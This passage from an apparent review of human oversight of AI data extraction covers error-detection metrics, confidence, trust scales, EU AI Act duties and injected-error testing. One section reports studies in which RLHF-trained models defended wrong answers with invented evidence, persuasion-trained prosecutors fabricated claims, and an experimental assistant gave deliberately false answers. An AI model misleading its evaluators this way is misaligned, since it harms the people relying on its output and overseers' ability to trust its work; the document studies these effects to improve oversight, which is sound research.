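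A few very slow judgments can distort an average. If five judgments take 10, 15, 20, 25 and 130 seconds, the mean is 40 seconds, although four of the five took 25 or less. The usual remedy is to analyse the logarithms of the times. Converting the average logarithm back into seconds gives the *geometric mean*, which is 25 here. The geometric mean is better for comparing typical judgments, but the cost of hourly labour depends on the total time, including the slow judgments, so a paper should report both means.

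Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, used logarithms in a mixed-effects model. Their 86 programmers judged *assertions*, lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result. A language model had written the assertions, and half of those shown were wrong. These are the average times:

| | Judged correctly | Judged incorrectly |
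|---|---|---|
| Right assertion | 103 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Wrong assertion | 123 seconds (caught) | 97 seconds (missed) |

The programmers spent about 110 seconds on a wrong assertion on average, including both the 49% they caught and the rest, which they accepted more quickly. Counting only the correct judgments would give 123 seconds.

Irons and colleagues analysed only correct judgments, which discards the time people spent on errors they missed. It can also discard useful reading time, as when someone reads the whole article, misjudges the first answer and then judges the other four correctly.

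The restriction also changes the mix of judgments in each average. Based on the published accuracy and acceptance rates, about 85% of the explanation group's correct judgments were acceptances of right answers, compared with 74% in the article group. If accepting a right answer took everyone 20 seconds and catching an error took everyone 40, the explanation group would average 23 seconds and the article group 25, even though neither group was faster at either task. That difference is far too small to explain the real gap of 20 seconds, but the same effect could fully account for a small gap in another study.

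### Seconds per error caught

People can nearly always work faster by checking less, which psychologists call the *speed-accuracy trade-off*. An aid that halves the time per answer may have made checking easier, or it may have persuaded people to do less of it. One way to combine speed and detection is

seconds per error caught = T / (e × D),

where *T* is the average time per answer, *e* the error rate and *D* the detection rate. With the published times and the detection rates derived from accuracy and acceptance, the CSIRO groups compare as follows:

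| Group | Seconds per answer | Answers checked per error caught | Seconds per error caught | Minutes per error caught, if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 45.8 | 4.5 | 207 | 21 |
| Passage | 33.0 | 4.1 | 136 | 14 |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 8.2 | 209 | 21 |

The explanation group took about as long as the article group for each error it caught. Its members judged each answer in a little over half the time the article group took, but they went through almost twice as many answers to catch an error. The passage group needed about a third less time per error caught than either of the other groups.

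These figures are approximate because the times for correct judgments are applied to all judgments, and the figures are calculated by dividing group averages instead of starting from each person's results. If the explanation group's incorrect judgments took only 20 seconds each, its figure would be about 200 seconds instead of 209. The last column also depends on people checking just as quickly and accurately when errors are rare.

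If a curator needs two minutes to restore each wrongly rejected answer, the total time per error caught rises to about 242 seconds for the article, 191 for passages and 222 for explanations, so passages still take the least time.

Studies should always report the detection rate alongside time per error caught, because skimming can look efficient on time alone. Someone who spends five seconds on each answer and catches 10% of the errors spends only 167 seconds per error caught at the CSIRO error rate. That is less time than the article group needed, but 90% of the errors remain in the table.

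A direct test would give every group the same time per table, for example three minutes, and compare detection rates, then repeat this with new participants at two and five minutes. If the article group catches more errors than the explanation group at every limit, explanations are worse even for a team in a hurry. The CSIRO data can't show this, because each group chose its own pace.

### What confidence ratings measure

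Answers to the question "How sure are you?" can provide three measures. *Average confidence* is how high a person's ratings tend to be. The review *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* defines the other two, which compare the ratings with the person's results. *Calibration* is how closely average confidence matches average performance, and *discrimination* is whether people are more confident in their right judgments than in their wrong ones.

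Suppose three checkers each judge 100 answers, get 70 right, and rate their confidence as a percentage:

| Checker | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Finn | 70% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 20 | 0 |
| Grace | 70% | 96% | 76% | 90% | 20 | 20 |

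Eva is perfectly calibrated, but her ratings don't show which 30 judgments are wrong. Finn and Grace have the same average and are equally overconfident, but only Grace's ratings would help a colleague decide what to check again.

For a team that checks tables, the most useful comparison is between checkers' confidence in the right answers and the wrong answers they accepted. If they are less sure of the wrong ones, the team can recheck the accepted answers with the lowest confidence ratings. Rejected answers don't need this comparison, because a second person can look at all of them.

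Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that the correlation between confidence and accuracy, an obvious measure of discrimination, is sensitive to response biases. They review alternatives from signal detection theory, including the probability that a randomly chosen right judgment has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. This probability is 50% if the ratings are uninformative and 100% if they separate right from wrong perfectly. Task performance can also distort confidence measures, so comparisons between groups with very different detection rates need care.

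Measuring calibration requires confidence ratings in percentages, which can be compared with how often participants are right. The CSIRO participants rated their confidence out of 5, and nobody told them that a 4 meant being right 80% of the time. With two possible verdicts, a percentage scale can run from 50% (a guess) to 100%.

Average confidence was almost the same in the three CSIRO groups, although the explanation group missed more than half of the errors and the passage group missed about a fifth. Irons and colleagues don't report confidence separately for right and wrong judgments, so readers can't tell whether people had doubts about the errors they accepted.

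Kaufman and colleagues do report it. Their programmers were about equally sure in all four cases, with average confidence between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5. Comments that described only part of what an assertion required raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 without a comment, but the programmers judged assertions less accurately with these comments than with complete ones.

### Confident people who missed errors

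Two other 2026 experiments show the same gap between how sure people feel and how well they check. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people three rounds of three questions about short videos on the Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. Some participants had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant with access to the videos. For one group, the assistant was helpful in the first two rounds, then gave plausible but false answers in the last.

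In that round, people who hadn't watched the part of the video with the answer were right only about 20% of the time. Their accuracy was 29 to 32 percentage points lower than that of people who hadn't watched it and had no assistant. Among people who had watched it, the gap was 5 to 9 points. Average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 whether people had no assistant, a helpful one or a deceptive one.

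Some participants became suspicious. The share who asked the assistant and then checked the video rose from 7.9% with the helpful assistant to 15.7% with the deceptive one for videos under a minute, and from 9.9% to 13.8% for longer videos. This may be why the deceptive assistant saved less time. In the last round, people with the helpful assistant were 15% faster than people without AI on short videos and 37% faster on longer ones. People with the deceptive assistant were slightly slower than those without AI on short videos and 24% faster on longer ones.

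Participants chose whether to watch, so those who did may already have been more careful. Almost all of the assistant's answers in the last round were false, so the experiment can't show how many correct answers suspicious people would have rejected. Møller and colleagues stress that the result reflects trust built up over two good rounds and not a general effect of deceptive assistants.

*Looks Fine to Me* is closer to an injected-error experiment. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed a test, and in two it contained a *silent defect*, a mistake that the provided tests did not catch. Participants were told in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functions.

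Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. They missed the other 43, and for 34 of those they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was only slightly higher when they had caught the defect:

| | Defects fixed | Confidence, defect fixed | Confidence, defect missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three tasks | 10 of 36 | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Last three tasks | 18 of 35 | 4.22 | 3.94 |

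Participants saw their results after the first three tasks. They then caught more defects, perhaps because of practice, but Dissanayake and colleagues found no evidence that participants' confidence became better calibrated.

Time was a better indicator of whether people caught the defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 on those where they missed it, though the longer time includes repairing the code. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish the two outcomes.

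Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than asking how confident they were, but only for comparing the same person's work across tasks. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught the defect. The ratings could not be used to tell which people were more thorough. Experimenters who ask this question should therefore ask it after every article and compare each rating with that person's own average.

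Logs of activity can also mislead. In 65 of the 71 cases, people did something beyond running the required tests. They followed the main route to success in only 35 cases, by targeting a risk in the task and producing evidence that could expose the defect. In five of those 35, they didn't recognise what the evidence meant. Similarly, a log may show that a checker opened the capercaillie article and searched for "Cairngorms", but not whether they understood the sentence they found.

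A visible failure may make people more careful for only a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the effect needs a larger test.

### Scales for trust and workload

Irons and colleagues measured trust with the Short Trust in Automation Scale, in which people rate three statements from 1 to 7 and the score is the average. The researchers worded the statements as "I could trust the AI tool", "I was confident in the AI tool" and "The AI tool was reliable".

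In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) shortened an older 12-statement trust scale, which is too long to use repeatedly during a task. In one test, people read about an assistant that had recommended either a good or a bad phone plan. Average trust was 5.22 for the good assistant and 2.66 for the bad one, and the scores predicted whether people said they would follow its next recommendation. But nobody in this test used an assistant, and McGrath and colleagues note that intentions can differ from behaviour. The short scale leaves out the older scale's statements about integrity, such as whether the system is deceptive.

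There is no correct trust score for a tool that is right 70% of the time. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of trust scales, argues that a high or low score can't show whether someone has good judgment, which depends partly on whether their trust changes with evidence about the tool's performance. An experiment with two error rates can test whether trust changes in this way. If people trust a tool equally when 10% and 30% of its answers are wrong, their trust isn't responding to the difference in performance.

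The NASA Task Load Index normally has six questions. Irons and colleagues dropped the two on physical demand and time pressure and averaged the other four. One of the four asks people how successful they were, so someone who misses errors but believes they did well can get a lower workload score. Reporting each question separately would avoid this. Scores from studies that kept different questions are not comparable.

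A lower workload can also mean that people checked less. The passage and explanation groups reported nearly the same workload (9.7 and 9.5), although one caught about twice as many errors as the other.

### When trust falls but behaviour doesn't

Lower trust doesn't necessarily lead people to make more corrections. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary source citations with an experimental tool of the same name. The tool splits an AI answer about research papers into separate claims, matches each claim to evidence in the papers, and points out unsupported claims and omissions. The results cover 26 NASA researchers, who used each interface once to check and edit a roughly 300-word AI-written text about papers on Mars missions.

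The researchers measured reliance by how little people changed the text:

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced) / (words in the longer version).

They left out common words such as "the". A score of 1 means that the person changed nothing that counted.

| Measure | Citations | PaperTrail | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
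| Reliance (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in the edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | No |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |

People trusted the model less after using PaperTrail, but they did not edit its text more. Over half mentioned a lack of time, because the instructions suggested 20 minutes per task and the system was slow. One wrote that they had relied on the AI more because of the time limit.

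The reliance score does not separate missed errors from good sentences that needed no change, because the texts had no planted errors and no answer key. If Martin-Boyle and colleagues had planted known errors, they could have counted how many of them people corrected.

### Why the correlation doesn't show that trust causes acceptance

In the CSIRO study, people who trusted the AI more accepted more of its answers (r = 0.57). This correlation doesn't establish that lowering trust would make people catch more errors.

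Part of the correlation between trust and acceptance comes from combining the three groups. The explanation group was higher on both, which would produce a correlation of about 0.2 even if the two were unrelated within each group. Based on the published averages and effect sizes, the correlation within the groups was probably about 0.5, so most of the relationship remains after accounting for group differences.

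The larger problem is that people rated their trust only after judging all 15 answers. Someone who has marked 13 of 15 answers as correct has good reason to agree that "the AI tool was reliable". Careful checking could also explain both results, because a person who catches every error accepts about 70% of the answers and knows that the tool is often wrong.

The PaperTrail results show how easily such a correlation can change. Trust and reliance had a correlation of 0.57 when people used ordinary citations, but 0.06 when they used PaperTrail. The first figure matches the CSIRO result by coincidence. Because the study had 26 people, both estimates are imprecise, and the second is compatible with any value from about −0.3 to 0.4.

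It helps to measure trust before the decision or task being studied. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) related the trust people reported after one decision to whether they adopted the AI's answer in the next. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) measured how comfortable people were with delegating to AI before they started. People who were more comfortable were more confident in their work (correlation 0.68), but graders did not find that work significantly more valid or complete.

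Even when people rate their trust earlier, some other trait could explain both trust and acceptance. An experimenter can also test for *mediation*, meaning that an aid changes reliance by changing trust. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested this for an assistant's warmth and use of personal context. It found a small link between trust in the assistant's competence and reliance, but no evidence of mediation.

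Testing whether trust causes acceptance requires changing trust while keeping everything else the same. A random half of the participants could read that the tool did well in an earlier test, and the other half that it did badly. All of them would then check the same answers with the same passages. The three trust questions, asked before the first answer and after each article, would show whether the description changed trust and how long the change lasted. If participants who read that the tool did well then accept more wrong answers, trust is the likely cause. If they also accept more right answers, lowering trust would catch more errors but also cause more false rejections.

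## What the results say about oversight in real use

Irons and colleagues randomly assigned people to the three kinds of support, so the gap in error detection probably came from the support rather than from differences between the people. That conclusion applies to members of the public checking short popular articles, with 15 particular wrong answers and an error rate of 30%.

The claim that people with the article open catch about three quarters of an extraction tool's errors goes much further beyond the results. That figure would have to hold for other checkers, for research papers, for natural errors and for lower error rates, at which people tend to miss a larger share of the errors. The ranking of the aids may change less under these conditions than the detection rates. Tiredness, for example, will probably lower detection with every aid, but it could also change the ranking, because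 a tired checker may stop opening the article and still glance at a passage next to the answer.

### From a short test to a working week

Participants in an experiment know that someone will look at their judgments, and they have nothing else to do. Irons and colleagues also excluded people who hardly used the supporting information. At work, a researcher with a deadline can mark a whole column as checked without reading it.

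There is little evidence on how often people check AI output in everyday use. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they check AI output at least some of the time. That could mean checking every answer or one in fifty, and people may overstate how careful they are. Kelley and colleagues note that researchers have rarely studied checking in everyday settings. They cite one exception, a survey in which office workers said lack of time kept them from thinking critically about AI output.

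The working day is also longer than the 17-minute CSIRO session. EU rules allow airport security officers to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which officers with a high workload began to miss more prohibited items after ten minutes. Their detection rate fell by 2% at first, and then faster as the shift went on.

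People who check tables can set their own pace and take breaks, so they may tire more slowly. Practice may also make up for some of the fatigue. Experimenters can test this by giving people two hours of work, spreading the injected errors evenly over it, and comparing how many people catch in each quarter.

Checking AI-extracted answers for months may affect people in ways that a single session can't show. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They review research that links heavy use of AI with weaker critical thinking, less vigilance and lost skills. Their article is a position paper, and the studies it cites cover tasks such as writing essays and programming. Still, the same could plausibly happen to someone who spends a year confirming sample sizes without ever having to find one. A team could test for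 this by asking its checkers to extract data from a few articles without AI answers every six months and comparing their scores over time.

### Errors nobody planned for

Experiments with injected errors test only whether people catch the kinds of mistakes the experimenter thought of. Suppose two articles report the same clinical trial, and the AI system fills in one row for each. Every cell is correct, but a review that includes both rows counts the patients twice. If people in an experiment can only mark each cell right or wrong, the experiment can't measure how often they notice this error, because they have no way to record it.

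Mitchell and colleagues make a similar point about AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. Developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list all the ways they might fail. An extraction tool with fixed fields can fail in fewer unexpected ways, but vague field definitions can still cause errors. If a field called "sample size" doesn't specify whether to count the people who entered the trial or those who finished it, the tool may mix the two, and each value will still match a sentence in its article.

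Experimenters can learn about errors they didn't inject by adding an open question at the end, such as "Is anything else wrong with this table?" The answers won't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many such errors there were, but they can reveal kinds of error to inject in later experiments.

### Answers trained to win approval

Most language models go through a training stage that could make their errors harder to catch. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the first model so that its answers score highly. This training reinforces errors that the raters overlook.

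*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses one way that training can make a model too ready to agree with users. If raters prefer answers that match what the user already assumes, the reward model scores agreement highly, and further training makes the model agree more often. This matters for checking because a request to explain why an answer is right, like the one used to produce the CSIRO explanations, presupposes that the answer is right.

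The best-known experiment on people used models that are now very old. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. They hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and paid them twice as much for a correct judgment as for a wrong one. The evaluators could see the story but had three minutes per question, far too little time to read it all.

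RLHF barely improved the model's answers, but it made the evaluators more likely to approve them. Wen and colleagues ran the test with two reward models, one trained on ratings of this task and the other on general ratings of chatbots. The table shows the evaluators' detection rates:

| Reward model | Detection before RLHF | Detection after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on this task | 59% | 35% |
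| Trained on general chatbot ratings | 53% | 30% |

In a separate test with computer programs, detection fell by 18 points. The evaluators reported that the trained story model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and concluded that faults in the training set-up probably caused much of the effect. During training, the software cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the right answer. The reward model never saw the story. The training could therefore make the model more convincing but hardly more accurate.

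When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and made other changes, including using a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. They report that the original team regards the limited information as a realistic part of the design because human raters often lack information too.

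The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It casts much less doubt on the finding that matters for checkers, which is that people who had the source but little time accepted more wrong answers from a model that had learned to sound convincing.

Newer studies deliberately train models to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about political issues in three experiments with 76,977 people, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Special training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and special instructions up to 27%. When these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate. Unlike extractions, though, political arguments can't be settled by checking a single document.

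Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used a task in which claims can be checked against a document. They had small language models act as the prosecutor in historical London criminal trials, each with a fixed list of evidence. Training rewarded the models almost entirely for moving a juror towards a conviction. When the juror was hard to convince, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

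The juror was also a language model, so the experiment can't show whether people would have believed the invented claims. Someone with the list of evidence might have rejected many of them. When the researchers used a fixed version of the trained model to judge the invented claims, it recognised those from late in training more easily than the early ones. The inventions also weren't inevitable. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable arguments, a few honest examples and penalties for misleading tactics.

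Extraction tools could learn to write more misleading explanations if developers train them on checkers' approvals, because every error a checker accepts would count as a success. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this kind of feedback loop in AI agents. An experimenter could test for it by showing two groups the same wrong answers, giving one group explanations the model wrote before this training and the other group explanations it wrote afterward. If the second group catches fewer errors, the training has made the explanations more misleading.

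### What oversight needs besides detection

Someone who spots an error may not have the power to act on it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw on law, psychology, philosophy and computer science to define effective oversight. They say its main purpose is to reduce risk, and argue that the overseer has to meet four conditions. The table applies these conditions to extraction checking.

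| Condition | What a checker needs | What the CSIRO study covered |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Authority to change a cell, hold back the table or stop using the tool | Nothing, because the ticks and crosses had no consequences |
| Epistemic access | The article, and some knowledge of how the tool tends to fail | Access to the article or an aid, which differed between groups |
| Self-control | Enough time and attention to follow through | Attention over a short session at the person's own pace |
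| Fitting intentions | A wish to get the data right | Very little, because participants had no stake in the data |

Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give people influence. A checker's ability to flag a doubtful cell is a pseudo-option if the project leader exports the table without reading the flags. The checker could then detect every error without preventing any harm.

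Finding an error is also easier than correcting it. If checkers catch 74% of the errors and enter the right value for a made-up 80% of those, 59% of the errors are corrected. The CSIRO participants never had to supply the right answer, so their results don't show the real rate. An experimenter can measure it by adding a text box that opens after each cross.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to work. In *handover*, a person takes over where the AI system fails, for example by extracting data from a scanned article that the software can't read. *Error detection* means noticing bad output and deciding whether to overrule it. In *synergy*, people correct the system's mistakes and leave its good answers alone, so together they can do better than either alone. Experiments with injected errors measure error detection well, and false rejection rates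 help show how far a team is from synergy.

They also describe several layers of oversight, so one person doesn't have to notice everything. In the *real-time* layer, the checker reviews single answers. In the *systemic* layer, someone looks at results across many articles. If the tool keeps taking sample sizes from the abstract, that person can rewrite the field's instructions so that checkers don't have to catch the same mistake in every article. In the *compliance* layer, someone makes sure that the team meets its obligations, such as carrying out the checks it promised in its review protocol.

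Poorly designed oversight can also give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Irons and colleagues note that many policies make the user responsible for the accuracy of AI-generated answers. A checker who has to approve 500 cells in a morning may be accountable under such a policy, but can't realistically verify them all.

Supervising an agent is harder than checking a table. If an agent searches for studies, extracts the data and runs the statistics, its user has to follow many intermediate steps while doing their own work. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve one step after another stop paying attention to what they approve. They argue that reviewing the output is not enough, partly because some actions are hard or impossible to undo. A wrong cell, by contrast, usually does no harm until someone uses the table.

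Detection rates for table cells are therefore poor evidence of how well people supervise agents. An experiment on agents would need to inject errors into the agents' steps, such as a search that leaves out one database, as well as into the final table. It could also test remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose, including deliberate interruptions that make people stop and think, rotation of supervisors, and regular practice to keep up supervisors' skills.

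### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems and mentions the risk that people will rely on them too much. Under Article 14, *providers*, who develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires *deployers*, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

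Article 14(4)(b) of the EU AI Act requires the provider to enable the people in charge of oversight to "remain aware" of *automation bias*, which it describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. According to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and apparently the first that any EU law has mentioned explicitly.

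These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in its Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product.

A tool that extracts data from scientific articles will usually not be high-risk under the EU AI Act. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or if its intended use appears in Annex III. Annex III covers areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, but not filling in tables for systematic reviews. The Act also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

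The same software could be high-risk if it were adapted to help a court establish the facts of a case from its files, or built into a medical device that extracts data from patient records. The classification depends on the intended use, so a developer who adapts a literature tool for such a purpose needs to assess it again.

Even where Article 14 applies, making people aware that the AI can be wrong may not help much. In the DeepMind fact-checking experiment, people over-relied on the AI despite repeated warnings that it made mistakes. But Irons and colleagues cite a study in which AI answers that expressed doubt in the first person lowered users' trust and made them more accurate. The way an AI's answers signal doubt may therefore matter more than whether users have been warned about mistakes.

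Laux and Ruschemeier criticise how the Act divides responsibility. The provider has the duty to enable awareness of automation bias, but this bias also depends on conditions that the deployer controls, such as workload and training. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that someone relied too much on a system requires knowing what the right decision would have been, which is often unknown.

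Injected errors solve part of this problem. A provider could measure how many errors people catch with and without the product's explanations. A deployer could keep the product the same and compare how many they catch at quotas of 50 and 150 answers an hour. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards for the Act to refer to the latest research on automation bias. Results like these would let a standard require something more specific than a warning label.

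### Hiding known errors in live work

Airports use injected errors to measure how well security officers perform during real work. In *threat image projection*, software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. An officer who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the software added the item. If it did, the officer has to inspect the bag again without the added image.

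The images measure officers' performance, give them feedback that real bags rarely provide, and counteract the tendency to miss rare targets. EU rules require extra training for officers who detect too few of them.

The largest study of the method is encouraging. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Officers' performance on the projected images predicted how they did in nearly 1,200 of these tests. (An earlier study had found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.)

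The projected images don't always look real. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 officers rate 600 of them. The officers found visible flaws or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, in 34% of cases. They found these problems in 8% of cases when the item was projected onto a bag and 65% when it was projected onto loose belongings in a tray. Riz à Porta and colleagues worry that officers may learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. Checkers could likewise learn to look for unusual wording instead of errors if injected answers are worded differently from the tool's own.

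Measuring one person takes many errors. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected images per officer gave a *reliability* of 0.7, provided that the images were not too easy. This means that 70% of the variation in officers' scores reflected real differences between them and the rest was chance. They recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the individual. Reliability changes with the number of images according to the Spearman–Brown formula,

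new reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where *r* is the original reliability and *k* is how many times as many images there are. With *r* = 0.7 for 100 images, 20 images give a reliability of only 0.32, and it takes about 171 to reach 0.8.

If checkers differ from one another about as much as airport officers do, a manager would need to give each person 171 injected errors to assess them fairly. With injected errors in 3% of answers, that means 5,700 answers, or about 52 hours of checking at 33 seconds each. Twenty errors per person are too few to judge individuals fairly, but the results of a whole team can still be useful. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, also recommend pooling data and using a large and representative collection of threat items.

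A team can try this with extractions by having someone confirm the original answers, then injecting errors into randomly chosen cells. Like airport officers, checkers should know that some errors are planted but not where they are. Knowing this may make them check more carefully, but if the team always works this way, the measured detection rate still applies to its normal work.

### Estimating the errors nobody caught

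Injected errors also allow a team to estimate how many natural errors are still in its table. Suppose the team hides 20 errors and its checkers catch 14, or 70%. They also catch 35 natural errors. If they catch natural errors at the same rate, the table originally contained

35 / 0.70 = 50

natural errors, so the checkers missed 15.

With only 20 injected errors, the estimate is rough. The checkers caught 14 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate of about 48% to 86%. That puts the total number of natural errors between 41 and 73, and the number missed between 6 and 38. If the checkers had caught 70 out of 100 injected errors, the range for the total would be 45 to 58. Both ranges for the total are slightly too narrow, because they ignore the role of chance in catching the 35 natural errors.

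A second person has to confirm that those 35 were errors. If five of them were correct answers that a checker rejected by mistake, the estimate falls from 50 to 43.

The whole calculation assumes that natural errors are as hard to catch as injected ones. If they aren't, the estimate can be far off:

| True detection rate for natural errors | Natural errors in all | Natural errors missed |
|---|---|---|
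| 90% | 39 | 4 |
| 70% | 50 | 15 |
| 50% | 70 | 35 |
| 35% | 100 | 65 |

The airport results suggest that officers who find more projected images also find more real items. That can be true even if everyone finds real items harder to spot, so the results don't show that the two rates are equal, which the estimate requires them to be.

A team can reduce the problem by calculating the estimate separately for each type of field. Suppose half of the 20 injected errors were in simple fields, where checkers caught 9 of 10, and half were in fields with lists or summaries, where they caught 5 of 10. Of the 35 natural errors they caught, 9 were in simple fields and 26 in the others. The estimate is then 9 / 0.9 + 26 / 0.5, or 62 natural errors, of which they missed 27. The checkers caught the same total number of injected and natural errors as before, but the estimated number of missed errors is almost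 twice as high because most of the natural errors were in the difficult fields.

When checking is finished, the team has to remove every injected error, including the six that nobody caught, or the test will make the dataset worse. The safest method is to keep the original answers in a separate log, restore all 20 automatically, and block the export until the table matches the log. If a checker corrected an injected error, someone should compare the correction with the original answer, since a difference means one of them is wrong.

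The team also has to remove the injected errors before anything else uses the table. SCILIRE, for instance, gives corrected records to its language model as examples. An injected error in one of those records could cause new mistakes in later extractions, and those mistakes would not be in the log.
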